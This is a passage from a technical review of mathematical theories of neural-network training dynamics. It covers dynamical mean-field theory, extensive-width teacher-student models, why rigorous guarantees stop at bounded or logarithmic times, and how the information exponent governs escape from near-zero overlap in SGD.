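| DMFT of Bordelon and Pehlevan | d, depth, number of examples, time | Width of every hidden layer | Kernels for pairs of examples and times |

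The last theory therefore also holds only over bounded times. At finite width N, the kernels fluctuate by about 1/√N around their limits, and these deviations can grow during training. Montanari and Urbani take the limit in n and d first and then in the width, and find that wide networks overfit only at times that grow with their size.

### When the width grows with the dimension

A layer with as many units as there are input features falls between these limits. If the student and teacher each have 560 units and d = 560, there are 313,600 overlaps between their units. Each is about 0.04 in size at the start, too small to be informative about any one pair of units. But their squares sum to about 560, the same order as if every student unit matched one teacher unit exactly, so the overlaps together cannot be ignored.

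*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* handles this by following moments of the overlaps. The order parameter Q_p is the sum of their p-th powers divided by the width k, computed separately for teacher with teacher, teacher with student and student with student. These numbers determine the error exactly:

L = Σ_p (μ_p²/p!) · (Q_p,teacher − 2Q_p,cross + Q_p,student)

Here L is the full mean squared error and μ_p is the degree-p coefficient of the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. The first term measures how well the student has learned the linear part of the teacher's function, the second the quadratic part, and so on.

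The paper's "master equations" for the Q_p do not close, since each involves further combinations of overlaps. Two assumptions make them usable early in training. One is that the order parameters concentrate, which mathematicians have proved only for networks with few units. The other is that any finite group of overlaps is jointly Gaussian, as it is at a random start. The linear and quadratic parts then follow a small closed system. The formula for L shows how much of the error each part accounts for when a ReLU student learns a ReLU teacher of the same width:

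| Stage | Steps needed, up to constants | Time t = steps/d | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Linear part | d/η | 1/η | 0.18 |
| Quadratic part | d²/η | d/η | 0.023 |
| Individual units specialise | d³/(η log d) | d²/(η log d) | Above zero |

Only the linear stage fits within a bounded horizon at a fixed learning rate. The first two stages remove 97% of the error before any student unit matches a teacher unit. When specialisation begins, the overlaps stop being Gaussian and the closed system fails. A ReLU student then tends to get stuck because some of its units line up with the negative of a teacher unit. A tanh network has no quadratic part, so it goes straight from the linear stage to specialisation.

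The closed equations followed the test error in simulations with d = 100 and 400 hidden units down to the plateau before specialisation, and down to zero for a quadratic activation. The predicted start of specialisation matched runs at η = 0.1 with up to 560 units and 560 features. The match extended to a learning rate at which a simple estimate of SGD noise would predict trouble. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* attributes this to "quadratic shielding", in which the network quickly corrects random steps that spoil the linear and quadratic parts it has already learned, so most of the noise never accumulates. For ReLU this would raise the largest usable learning rate about 75-fold. The calculation assumes that the weights stay exactly where those two parts are correct, and measurements of how far the overlaps drift support this.

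Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, treat reused data. Their units square their inputs, so the output depends on the weight matrix W only through the d × d matrix Z = WWᵀ, and learning means recovering the teacher's matrix Z*. Such a matrix has about d² unknown entries, and the number of examples is therefore αd², with α fixed. For the squared loss, the limiting equation is

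dW/dt = 2 [ ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) (𝒢(s) + Z* − Z(s)) ds ] W − (gradient of the penalty)

where 𝒢 is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise and R a response function, both determined self-consistently. With unlimited data, the noise and the memory vanish, leaving the pull from Z towards Z*. At d = 100 and α = 1, the equation replaces 10,000 examples with a 100 × 100 noise matrix and a few scalar functions, but W keeps its full size. Martin and colleagues believe that no finite set of order parameters could replace it while still giving the error.

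Their derivation uses the path-integral methods of physics and is not a proof. It also replaces the matrices that the inputs form, xxᵀ minus the identity, with Gaussian matrices of the same mean and covariance. The claimed agreement holds up to any fixed time. To describe the end of training, they also assume that the memory fades and the noise settles. Under these assumptions, the final Z is Z* plus a certain amount of noise, with a constant subtracted from all eigenvalues because of the penalty and only the largest eigenvalues that remain positive kept, at most as many as there are hidden units. A few scalar equations give the amount of noise and the final error.

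Simulations of gradient descent, mostly at d = 100, closely matched the predicted errors and eigenvalue distributions. They also supported the prediction that a student needs fewer than d units to do as well as one with d or more. For students below that threshold width, a stability calculation gives an average sensitivity to perturbations that grows like log d. At d = 100, log d is only 4.6, so simulations of this size give little evidence about whether an instability appears in the limit.

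Online SGD with noise that does not vanish behaves differently again. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) train both layers of a student whose width is proportional to d, on a teacher with a few hidden directions. They split the first-layer weights into a signal part along the teacher's directions and a complement orthogonal to them. The complement stays evenly spread at infinite width and fixed d, but not here, because each example moves all the units along the same input, by amounts that share a component depending on the teacher's label. Over many steps, these shared movements add up to a few preferred directions, which appear as eigenvalues far above the rest (spikes) in the matrix of inner products between the units' complements.

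The state that Demir and Doğan follow consists of the second-layer weights, the signal part and this k × k table. They prove that the injected noise splits into an even part and a structured part, and that a simpler process, in which fresh Gaussian noise with the same covariance drives the complement, has the same test error as SGD in the limit, up to τd steps for any fixed τ. The proofs require smooth, bounded activation functions, but many of the simulations use ReLU. With 1,000 features, 1,000 units and 2,000 steps, the largest eigenvalue was 63, compared with a maximum of about 4 for the initial random weights. Halving the size roughly halved this eigenvalue, so its share per unit stayed roughly constant, as expected for an effect that survives in the limit. That share was 5.5% of the complement's average squared length and 40% of the signal's.

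With 300 features and 300 units, freezing the directions of the complement gave a lower test error than training them. This does not show that the spikes caused the extra error, because freezing also stopped the complement from growing in length. A further reduced model, with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300, learned as well as the frozen one. But it needs the teacher's direction in advance, so it is useful for studying the network rather than as a training method.

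### Depth as a second kind of time

A deep network can also resemble a process that runs in time, where each layer changes a state vector slightly and the final state is the output. Such models are called neural ordinary differential equations. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (Urbani, 2026) solves one with DMFT. A state of d numbers evolves under a random force that depends on a hidden vector θ*. The student is given the random force but not θ*, and it is trained only on the initial and final states of each run. It simulates the path with its current estimate θ, compares its final state with the true one, and propagates the error backwards along the path to update θ.

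The equations have two time variables, one for the path through the network and one for training. They track correlation and response functions of the teacher's state, the student's state and the backward error signal, each at pairs of points in both times. Every example is new, but the equations still contain memory of earlier training steps because the same random force acts in every run. Each example gives d numbers instead of one label, and learning becomes visible after a number of training steps that does not grow with d. If the force depends on θ* only through its square, learning starts later, after a time of order log d.

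This derivation is also heuristic. Urbani compared it with simulations at d = 100, averaged over several random forces, and the predicted overlap between θ and θ* followed the simulated one towards 1. The solved model uses the same θ along the whole path, like a network whose layers share their weights. Urbani also describes, but does not solve, an extension in which θ varies along the path, which would be closer to an ordinary deep network.

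### Gaussian inputs and real ones

Most of these theories assume Gaussian inputs. Gaussian inputs can often replace other inputs because, as in the online equations, a unit's weighted sum over many features is nearly Gaussian. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, earlier work established this equivalence for narrow two-layer networks trained on certain structured inputs. The Gaussian inputs must have the same covariance as the inputs they replace, though, and the covariance of real data is far from isotropic. The same paper cites results in which online SGD finds the teacher sooner when the inputs have a few strong directions or when the hidden variables behind them are correlated.

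Training can destroy the equivalence. Suppose the inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, with standard Gaussian noise and ‖μ‖ = 3, and a unit has a weight vector of length √d. At a random start with d = 10,000, the cluster centres shift the unit's weighted sum by only about 0.03, so the sum is almost exactly Gaussian. Once the unit has aligned with μ, the sum has two peaks, at 3 and −3. A Gaussian of the same variance would put the sum between −1 and 1 for 25% of inputs, but the true figure is 2%. A unit with an S-shaped activation learns mainly from inputs whose sum is near zero, so the Gaussian theory would greatly overstate how much it still learns.

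Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, proves DMFT equations for such mixtures, in which every cluster has its own mean and covariance. The result covers full-batch first-order methods, including momentum. The equations also track the overlap of the weights with each cluster centre, and each cluster has its own correlation and response functions. The proof uses a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes instead of AMP. The theorem constructs a simpler random system with exactly the same distribution as a slightly perturbed version of training, even at finite size. Panahi also proposes corrections for finite d, but they depend on removing the perturbation by giving one of its real parameters an imaginary value, a step that has not been proved.

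The infinite-width DMFT needs no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, because they enter its equations only through their inner products. Bordelon and Pehlevan could therefore compare it directly with tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. At a width of 2,500, the predicted pre-activation distribution and kernels matched those of the trained network. Across ten repeats at each width, the agreement became nearly perfect from about 500 units. They also trained convolutional networks on a CIFAR classification task and found that the loss and kernels evolved in the same way at different widths if γ₀ stayed the same. This result supports the scaling with width, but they didn't compare these networks with a solution of the equations.

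The number of images is small because the theory's kernels grow quickly with it. With 100 time points, each kernel is a table of a million numbers for ten images, and would have 25 trillion for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Bordelon and Pehlevan mention another infinite-width theory that scales to data sets like CIFAR-10, but it describes a modified, projected form of gradient descent.

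## Why do the guarantees stop at a fixed time?

The theorems so far let d go to infinity at a fixed time, whereas in a real run d is fixed and the time grows. These two procedures can give different answers.

### Two limits in two orders

The value of t/(t + d) for large t and large d depends on how t and d grow together. If t stays at 10, the value is 0.0099 at d = 1,000 and 0.00001 at d = 1,000,000, and it goes to 0 as d grows. If d stays at 1,000, the value is 0.5 at t = 1,000 and 0.99 at t = 100,000, and it goes to 1 as t grows. If both grow with t = d, the value stays at 0.5.

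The dimension that a bounded-time theorem requires may depend on T. For this function, d must be at least about 99T to keep the distance from the limit below 0.01 up to time T, so no single d is large enough for all times.

If convergence were uniform over all times, the largest error at any time would go to zero as d grows, so a single large d would keep the error small throughout training. The limits in d and time could then be exchanged, and the final state of the limiting equations would also be the final state of a real run at large d. Online linear regression has this property because its dynamics contract, which keeps errors from accumulating. Celentano and colleagues prove convergence of whole paths, but only from time 0 to a fixed T.

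The order of limits still matters when a paper studies t → ∞. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* takes this limit for full-batch gradient descent, but only after n and d have gone to infinity. The result therefore describes where training settles within times that do not grow with d. At finite d, training may later leave that point.

### How small errors grow

To compare a real run with the limiting equations, proofs commonly use Grönwall's inequality, which bounds any quantity that grows at most in proportion to its own size. Let g(t) be the gap between the order parameters of the run and their predicted values. The dynamics can amplify an existing gap, at a rate of at most C·g for some constant C. The run also departs from the equations because d is finite, by at most ε per unit of time. Together,

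dg/dt ≤ C g + ε

Multiplying by exp(−Ct) and integrating from 0 to T gives

g(T) ≤ exp(CT) · (g(0) + ε/C)

Both g(0) and ε are typically of order 1/√d, the usual fluctuation of an average over d coordinates. So for some constant K,

g(T) ≤ K exp(CT)/√d

For any fixed T, this bound goes to zero as d grows. But it keeps the gap below a tolerance a only until

T = (log d)/(2C) − (1/C) log(K/a)

With C = K = 1 and a = 0.1, this time is 2.3 at d = 10⁴, 4.6 at d = 10⁶ and 6.9 at d = 10⁸. Multiplying d by a hundred adds only 2.3 units of time. A guarantee up to T = 10 requires d of about 5 × 10¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴⁵ if C is 5. Beyond a time of order log d, the bound is larger than any value the gap could take, so it gives no information.

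Several of the proofs described so far contain an exponential factor of this kind. In the proof for gradient flow, it appears when Celentano and colleagues remove the discount on late times. Fan and Wang use a version of the inequality for random processes to compare SGD with a process that updates its gradients only at the start of short intervals. They show that the mean squared difference per weight is proportional to the length of the interval, with a constant that depends on the time horizon. They let the intervals shrink only after n and d have gone to infinity.

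The infinite-width theory has the same difficulty, with the width m in place of d. In the standard estimate, described by Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, the squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks after training for time T is at most of order exp(T)/m. The width it requires for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the training time. A width somewhat larger than d is enough for T = log d, but T = d requires more than 10⁴³ hidden units even at d = 100.

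The constant C is a worst case over all states the system might visit. A sharper bound replaces CT with the integral, along the actual training path, of the rate at which perturbations can grow. That rate may be small or negative for much of the run. Glasgow and colleagues use this kind of information to avoid the exponential factor for some teacher-student problems.

### Errors in the conditioning argument

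In the AMP proof of state evolution, each step conditions on the results of all the earlier ones, and errors accumulate along the way. Rush and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, measured how fast. They studied AMP for recovering an unknown vector from n noisy linear measurements with a Gaussian matrix. The probability that an average such as the mean squared error at step t differs from the state-evolution prediction by more than ε is at most

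Kₜ exp(−κₜ n ε²), where Kₜ = C^(2t) (t!)^10 and κₜ = 1/(c^(2t) (t!)^22)

Here C and c are constants that do not depend on t, n or ε. For a fixed number of steps, the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially in n. But κₜ shrinks so quickly with t that the bound goes to zero only if n grows faster than (t!)^22. Since log t! is roughly t log t, t must grow more slowly than log n / log log n. That ratio is 4.1 at n = 10⁴, 5.3 at 10⁶ and 6.3 at 10⁸.

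The factorials come from the induction. The error at step t contains a term for each earlier step, so to keep the total below ε the proof must keep each term below about ε/t. The same tightening happens at every earlier step, so the first step must be accurate to about ε/t!. Rush and Venkataramanan believe that any proof by induction will inevitably depend on t!. They leave open whether a different analysis could allow more steps.

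These constants are very pessimistic. Even with c = 1, the factor (t!)^22 is about 10¹⁷ at t = 3, so the bound would require more than 10¹⁷ measurements to cover three steps. Yet Rush and Venkataramanan point to experiments in which state evolution predicts AMP very well with a few hundred measurements. The proof stops working at their limit on t, but the predictions may remain accurate well beyond it.

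The theorem also covers AMP only until its expected error becomes very small or stops improving. Near convergence, successive iterates point in almost the same direction. The conditioning argument relies on the new part of each iterate and loses accuracy as that part shrinks. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* makes a related assumption for gradient descent, that no two weight vectors and no two gradients along the path are exactly parallel.

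Gradient descent up to T = 10 at η = 0.05 takes 200 steps, far more than this bound can cover at any practical size. The bound is still useful as d → ∞. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* combines it with the mapping from gradient descent to AMP to show that, after any fixed number of steps, the run differs from the DMFT prediction by order 1/√d.

### Does the limit exist for all times?

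The limiting equations must also have a solution up to the time of interest, and not every equation does. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

For gradient flow, Celentano and colleagues prove that the DMFT equations have exactly one solution for all times. Their bounds on the correlation and response functions grow at most exponentially in t. When they add the noise of SGD, Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove this for all times only if the loss derivative is linear in the prediction, as in linear regression. For other losses, they prove that a solution exists up to a time T* of at least order

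δ²/(τ² M⁷ K²)

where δ = n/d, τ is the learning rate divided by the batch size, K is the number of hidden units, and M bounds how steeply the loss derivative and its own derivatives can change. Doubling the noise strength τ or the width K divides this estimate by 4, and doubling M divides it by 128. The dimension d does not appear, so a larger problem does not extend the guarantee.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi did not try to optimise the estimate, and they expect the solution to exist for all times, because the diffusion that the equations describe does not blow up in finite time under their assumptions. In concurrent work, Fan and Wang avoid this restriction for a similar class of smooth losses, proving convergence up to any fixed T for both the diffusion and SGD.

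Fan and Wang describe two main difficulties. The first is to define how the loss derivative responds to earlier changes in the prediction, because random jumps or Brownian noise in the prediction's path rule out the usual definition. The second is to show that SGD stays close to the process with less frequent gradient updates. This takes more work for losses such as the squared loss, whose gradient can be arbitrarily large. For these losses, they first prove a rough bound on the size of the weights. They then compare training with and without each example to show that no single prediction becomes too large, which lets them improve the first bound. Their equations for the diffusion are equivalent to those of Nishiyama and Imaizumi, so for the losses that both papers cover, the finite existence time comes from the proof method, not the equations. Fan and Wang leave the long-time behaviour to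 future work.

### An overlap that starts near zero

Better proofs can remove some of these limits, but not all of them. Suppose a weight vector of length 1 has overlap m with a hidden direction, and gradient flow increases m² at a rate set by λ:

dm/dt = λ m (1 − m²)

If the vector starts in a random direction, its overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.01 at d = 10⁴. While m is small, the factor 1 − m² is close to 1, so

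m(t) ≈ exp(λt)/√d

This becomes a visible overlap when exp(λt) is about √d, at

t = (log d)/(2λ)

For λ = 1, the time log(d)/(2λ) is 4.6 at d = 10⁴, 6.9 at d = 10⁶ and 9.2 at d = 10⁸. The exact solution, m(t) = exp(λt)/√(d + exp(2λt)), is about 0.71 at that time and then approaches 1.

As d goes to infinity, the initial overlap goes to zero. The limiting equation therefore starts at m = 0, where its right-hand side is zero, so the solution stays there. The table gives the overlap for λ = 1.

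| Time t | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁶ | d = 10⁸ | Limiting equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The overlap goes to zero along each row as d grows, as the limit theorem requires, but it goes to 1 down each column as t grows. Keeping the error at t = 10 below 0.1 requires d of about 5 × 10¹⁰, which is also the value given by the Grönwall bound with C = K = 1. The bound is almost exact here, so no better proof could extend the guarantee for the zero solution beyond a time of order log d.

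After the escape, however, the Grönwall bound greatly overestimates the gap between two runs that both start with a small positive overlap. At d = 10⁴, a tiny difference between their starting points grows by a factor of at most about 38, at around t = 4.3. By t = 10 the difference has shrunk to 0.2% of its original size because both runs approach m = 1, whereas the bound's factor exp(CT) is about 22,000.

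The escape time is also random. If the starting overlap is c/√d, with c a standard Gaussian variable, the overlap becomes visible at time (log d)/2 − log|c|. For the middle half of runs, this time falls between 0.14 before and 1.14 after (log d)/2. The spread does not shrink as d grows, so no single deterministic curve can describe every run near the escape.

### Missing guarantees and wrong predictions

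The bounded-time theorems don't cover times of order log d, but the predictions may still be correct there, as they are for online linear regression. In the example above, the prediction is wrong because the limiting equation gives an overlap of 0 at t = 10, by which time a run at d = 10⁴ has almost fully learned the direction. Neither case contradicts the theorems, which describe the limit as d grows with time held fixed, for example at t = 10.

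A similar failure can occur when training reuses data. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* calls a hidden direction hard if the average of the input's component along it does not depend on the label or on the input's components along the other hidden directions. In phase retrieval, for example, the label is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction, so positive and negative values of that component are equally likely for every label. The paper proves that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the weights have zero overlap with hard directions in the limit, and no later processing of the weights can recover one. The theorem holds at every fixed time, but it would be a mistake to extend its conclusion to times that grow with d.

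The later dynamics depend on the deviations of order 1/√d that DMFT leaves out. If the loss curves downwards in some direction at the point where training has settled, with curvature −λ, a small deviation in that direction grows as exp(λt), as in the example, and becomes visible after a time of order log d. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* uses the DMFT solution to compute the ratio n/d above which such a direction appears and is correlated with the hard directions.

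The analysis of the curvature at bounded times is rigorous, but the claim that this curvature then causes learning at times of order log d rests on a heuristic argument, which simulations support. For phase retrieval with one hidden unit, the predicted threshold of n/d ≈ 6.0 matched the ratio at which runs from random starting weights began to succeed, in dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000. So the bounded-time DMFT solution can help predict whether an escape will happen, although DMFT does not describe the escape itself.

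Starting the equations from the run's actual overlap of 1/√d works in the simple example, which has no other source of error. It may not be enough in real training, because finite data and gradient noise can cause further deviations of order 1/√d that DMFT leaves out. These deviations are as large as the starting overlap and grow with it, so they can change the escape time and even the sign of the learned direction.

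A start whose overlap does not shrink with d avoids the problem. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) uses a spectral initialisation, which takes the starting weights from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. A typical starting weight is then aθ* + u, where θ* is the corresponding teacher weight, a is a fixed overlap and u is Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a². The start depends on the training data, so the equation for the predictions gains an extra term to account for this. In the example above, a start at a = 0.3 would reach an overlap of 0.9 at t = 1.9 for every d, so a bounded horizon would cover this rise.

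### Is log d the best possible?

Han argues that for nonconvex gradient descent in general, a guarantee cannot extend beyond a number of iterations of order log d. The setting is a single-index model with many more examples than features. Han compares gradient descent with a deterministic sequence of vectors, which is gradient descent on the population loss with Gaussian data. Up to logarithmic factors, the distance between the two after t iterations is at most

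cᵗ / √min(d, n/d)

for some constant c > 1. If n/d grows at least as fast as some power of d, the bound stays small for up to a small constant times log d iterations.

Han calls this limit natural and unavoidable, because the assumptions allow problems in which gradient descent diverges rapidly after much more than log d iterations. Suppose, for example, that each iteration multiplies the run's deviation from its prediction by 1.1. A deviation of 1/√d then reaches order 1 after (log d)/(2 log 1.1) iterations, which is about 48 at d = 10⁴ and 72 at d = 10⁶. If nothing later stops the growth, the run ends up far from its prediction.

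The argument shows that no theorem with assumptions this weak can guarantee more for the whole class of problems, but a particular problem may behave much better. When gradient descent converges, Han proves guarantees for much longer runs under additional conditions.

Phase retrieval shows a different problem with long runs. Gradient descent from a random start can solve phase retrieval if there are enough examples, but Han notes that the mean-field theory for bounded times in effect replaces the random starting weights with the zero vector, from which its equations cannot describe the learning. The difficulty comes from the limit, which discards the small initial overlap with the signal, rather than from a diverging run.

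### When bounded time is enough

Celentano and colleagues argue that a bounded horizon is still useful because, in many problems of interest, training makes substantial progress and comes close to an optimum within it. This depends on scaling the loss so that the weights change noticeably in one unit of time. The theory then describes algorithms that need only T/η iterations, so the number of multiplications by the data matrix does not grow with d.

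In full-batch linear regression, for example, gradient flow shrinks the distance between the weights and the least-squares solution at least as fast as exp(−xt), where x is the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. For large d and n > d, this eigenvalue is close to (1 − 1/√δ)², with δ = n/d. The table gives the time within which the distance is certain to fall a hundredfold.

| n/d | Smallest eigenvalue | Time for a hundredfold fall | Iterations at η = 0.05 |
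|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.468 | 9.9 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 54 | 1,070 |
| 1.1 | 0.0022 | 2,100 | 43,000 |

None of these times grows with d, so for each ratio a long enough bounded horizon covers training until it is nearly complete. But close to n = d, the horizon has to be very long, and the two-time tables that DMFT needs then take a lot of computation.

The reply does not cover problems where learning begins only after a time of order log d. Celentano and colleagues still regard DMFT as useful there, and they cite two papers that build on their results, including *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They also expect that their proof technique can extend beyond bounded times.

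A logarithmic delay adds little computation, even though the limiting equation does not capture the learning at all. In the example with λ = 1 and d = 10⁸, the overlap becomes visible at t = 9.2, or after about 184 iterations at η = 0.05. On other tasks, learning starts only after a time that grows as a power of d.

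## What does the theory miss at the start of training?

Random starting weights have an overlap m of only about 1/√d with any hidden direction, which becomes zero in the bounded-time limit. Restarting from new random weights is very unlikely to produce a good start, because at d = 10,000 the chance that |m| exceeds 0.1 is about 10⁻²³. On some tasks, losing this small overlap does no harm, because the overlap grows immediately even from exactly zero. On others, as in the earlier example, the overlap stays at zero in the limiting equations, but a real student escapes after a delay that can be of order log d or much longer.

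### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (2020) that a single number largely determines the length of the delay for online SGD. Suppose a student and a teacher each have one hidden unit and use the same function g. Their weight vectors have fixed length, scaled so that the weighted sums λ (student) and ρ (teacher) are standard Gaussians with correlation m. The average loss then depends only on m.

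Hermite polynomials make this dependence explicit. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Dividing the j-th polynomial by √(j!) gives a normalised version hⱼ, and for correlated Gaussians the average of hⱼ(λ)hₖ(ρ) is m^j if j = k and zero otherwise. Let uⱼ be the average of g(z)hⱼ(z) over a standard Gaussian z, so that g is the sum of the terms uⱼhⱼ. Expanding the square gives the mean squared error, apart from label noise:

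⟨(g(λ) − g(ρ))²⟩ = 2 Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − m^j)

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which uⱼ is not zero. When the overlap m is near 0, the loss falls by an amount proportional to m^k, so the part of the gradient that increases m is proportional to m^(k−1).

| g(z) | Mean squared error | Force at small m | Force at m = 0.01 | Exponent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2(1 − m) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
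| z² − 1 | 4(1 − m²) | 8m | 0.08 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 12(1 − m³) | 36m² | 0.0036 | 3 |
| z³ | 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³) | 18 + 36m² | 18 | 1 |

The last two rows differ only by the term 3z, yet at m = 0.01 the force is 5,000 times as strong for z³ as for z³ − 3z. ReLU and sigmoid have exponent 1, and phase retrieval, where the label is z² or |z|, has exponent 2.

When k = 1, the force is not zero at m = 0, so the bounded-time limit describes the start correctly. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study such a case in an infinitely wide network. All overlaps start at exactly zero, and the second layer trains 1/ε times as fast as the first. The network learns the constant part of the target in time of order ε log(1/ε) and the linear part in time of order √ε log(1/ε). Neither time depends on d. Learning the quadratic part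 takes time at least of order ε^(1/4), and a small fraction of the units grows strongly while the others rearrange to preserve what the network has already learned.

### Escape without noise

Suppose first that each step follows the gradient of the average loss exactly. Let t be the number of steps divided by d, η the learning rate and c a constant that depends on g. While m is small, the overlap obeys

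dm/dt = η c m^(k−1)

For k = 2, m grows exponentially, as in the earlier example, and the escape takes a time of order log d. For k = 3, 1/m falls at the constant rate ηc from √d to about 1, so the escape takes t ≈ √d/(ηc). For any k ≥ 3, the escape time is of order d^((k−2)/2).

Nearly all of this time passes while the overlap is still too small to see. With k = 3 and d = 10,000, 1/m has to fall from 100 to about 1. Doubling m from 0.01 to 0.02 takes half of the total time, while doubling it from 0.5 to 1 takes about 1%.

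### Why noise makes the escape slower

Online SGD estimates the gradient from one example at a time. The noise in the gradient's component along the hidden direction is of order 1, and each step adds this noise to the overlap, scaled by η/d, where η is the learning rate. The noise partly cancels across steps, so after td steps it adds up to about η√(td)/d, or η√(t/d). This stays below the initial overlap of 1/√d only if η√t ≲ 1.

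Escape also requires the force to act for long enough, which means ηt ≈ d^((k−2)/2). Combining the two conditions gives

t ≈ d^(k−2) and η ≈ d^(−(k−2)/2)

so the student needs about d^(k−1) examples. With k = 3 and d = 10,000, the learning rate has to be about 0.01 and the run takes about 100 million examples. Noiseless descent at η = 1 would take about a million steps. (On a clock that includes the learning rate, both runs last a time of order √d, which is 100 here.)

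A larger learning rate would not help, because the noise also shrinks the overlap. Each step adds a random vector to the weights, with a squared length of order η²/d. Restoring the weights to their fixed length then shrinks every component, including the overlap, by a relative amount of about η²/d. The force increases the overlap by a relative amount of about ηm^(k−2)/d. At m = 1/√d, this increase exceeds the shrinkage only if η is below about d^(−(k−2)/2), the same value as before.

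Ben Arous and colleagues made this argument rigorous for a broad class of problems, including regression, phase retrieval and mixtures of Gaussians. The table gives, up to constants, the number of examples above which online SGD with a suitable step size reaches an overlap approaching 1, and the number below which the overlap stays near zero.

| Exponent k | Succeeds with far more than | Fails with far fewer than | Failure bound at d = 10,000 |
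|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d | 10,000 |
| 2 | d log² d | d log d | 92,000 |
| 3 | d² log² d | d² | 100 million |
| 4 | d³ log² d | d³ | 1 trillion |

For k of 3 or more, the failure result assumes the noise condition η√t ≲ 1 on the learning rate. If the learning rate is only bounded, the argument rules out success with fewer than about d^(k/2) examples, where the exponent is still above 1.

The success result applies when the initial overlap is positive. If k is even, this restriction doesn't matter, because −w is as good a solution as w. If k is odd and at least 3, the force has the same sign on both sides of zero, so a negative initial overlap is pushed up to zero, where the force vanishes.

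After the escape, training no longer depends much on k. Going from a small fixed overlap to nearly full overlap takes a number of examples proportional to d, so for k ≥ 2 the escape uses almost all the data when d is large. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues started four runs from random weights on each of two tasks, and the runs escaped at visibly different times. They used 300,000 examples for phase retrieval and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When the runs started at an overlap of m = 0.5 instead, 1.5 million examples were enough for both tasks, and the curves stayed close to those of gradient descent on the population loss.

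Physicists had studied the limiting equations by choosing a small positive starting overlap and letting d go to infinity first. The equations are correct for a student that starts with such an overlap, but reaching that overlap is the hard part of the problem.

### A student with the wrong function

The calculation also covers a student whose function differs from the teacher's. The loss then contains the term −2 Σⱼ uⱼ(teacher) uⱼ(student) m^j, which sums products of their Hermite coefficients, and the outcome depends on which coefficients are nonzero in both functions.

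If a linear student, g(z) = z, learns from the teacher z² − 1, every product of student and teacher coefficients is zero, so the loss is the same at every overlap and the student wanders without learning. If the second-order coefficients have opposite signs, the loss increases with m², so m = 0 is a minimum and SGD does not leave it in any time polynomial in d. The loss can also be −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. The exponent is then 2, so the student escapes with roughly d log² d examples, but it settles at the minimum m = 1/√2 and stays there for a very long time. A student can also make an easy target harder to learn. If the teacher has second- and fourth-order parts but the student lacks the second-order part, the exponent is 4 instead of 2.

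### Two layers that wait for each other

In a deeper network, an exponent of 1 no longer guarantees that learning starts immediately. Dai and Bruna (2026) study a simplified convolutional network in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*. Each input is a d × d table of Gaussian numbers, which can be pictured as d patches of d pixels. The teacher applies the same hidden direction β* to every patch, passes the d results through a nonlinear function φ, combines them using a second hidden direction θ*, and applies a nonlinear function again. The student has the same structure, and online SGD trains both its layers at once.

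Let a be the student's overlap with β* and b its overlap with θ*. If φ has information exponent 1, both are small at the start and their growth is approximately

da/dt = C b and db/dt = C a

How fast each layer learns depends on the other. If the student has not found β*, the second layer receives features unrelated to the teacher's, and if it has not found θ*, the error signal that reaches the first layer is useless. The overlaps a and b therefore stay at zero if both start there. Their sum starts at order 1/√d and grows as exp(Ct) while their difference shrinks, so both overlaps become visible together after a time of order log d. A single-layer problem with exponent 2 has a similar delay.

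Dai and Bruna prove that the student finds both directions with O(d log² d) examples, then reaches an overlap of 1 − ε with O(d log(1/ε)) more. At d = 1,000, d log² d is about 48,000, far below the million numbers in each input. Part of the logarithmic factor comes from the step size, which is of order 1/(d log d) during the escape to limit the noise.

Much of the proof deals with the second layer's inputs, which are not Gaussian because they are outputs of φ. Their weighted sum is nearly Gaussian if no single patch dominates it. The theorem therefore assumes the hidden directions are spread over many coordinates, and the proof bounds the remaining error throughout the run. With a larger information exponent, the growth rates become products such as a·b, and at the start this error is larger than the force. In the paper's simulations, online SGD did not learn in that case.

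### Random motion around zero

Near a fixed point, the random motion that the limiting equations leave out becomes visible in the magnified overlap M = √d·m. In the earlier matrix task with signal strength λ, the 2022 limit theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues gives, at step size 1/d and once the length of the weights has settled,

dM = 4(λ − 1) M dt + 2√2 dB

where B is a Brownian motion and t is the number of steps divided by d. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which combines random motion with a force proportional to the distance from zero.

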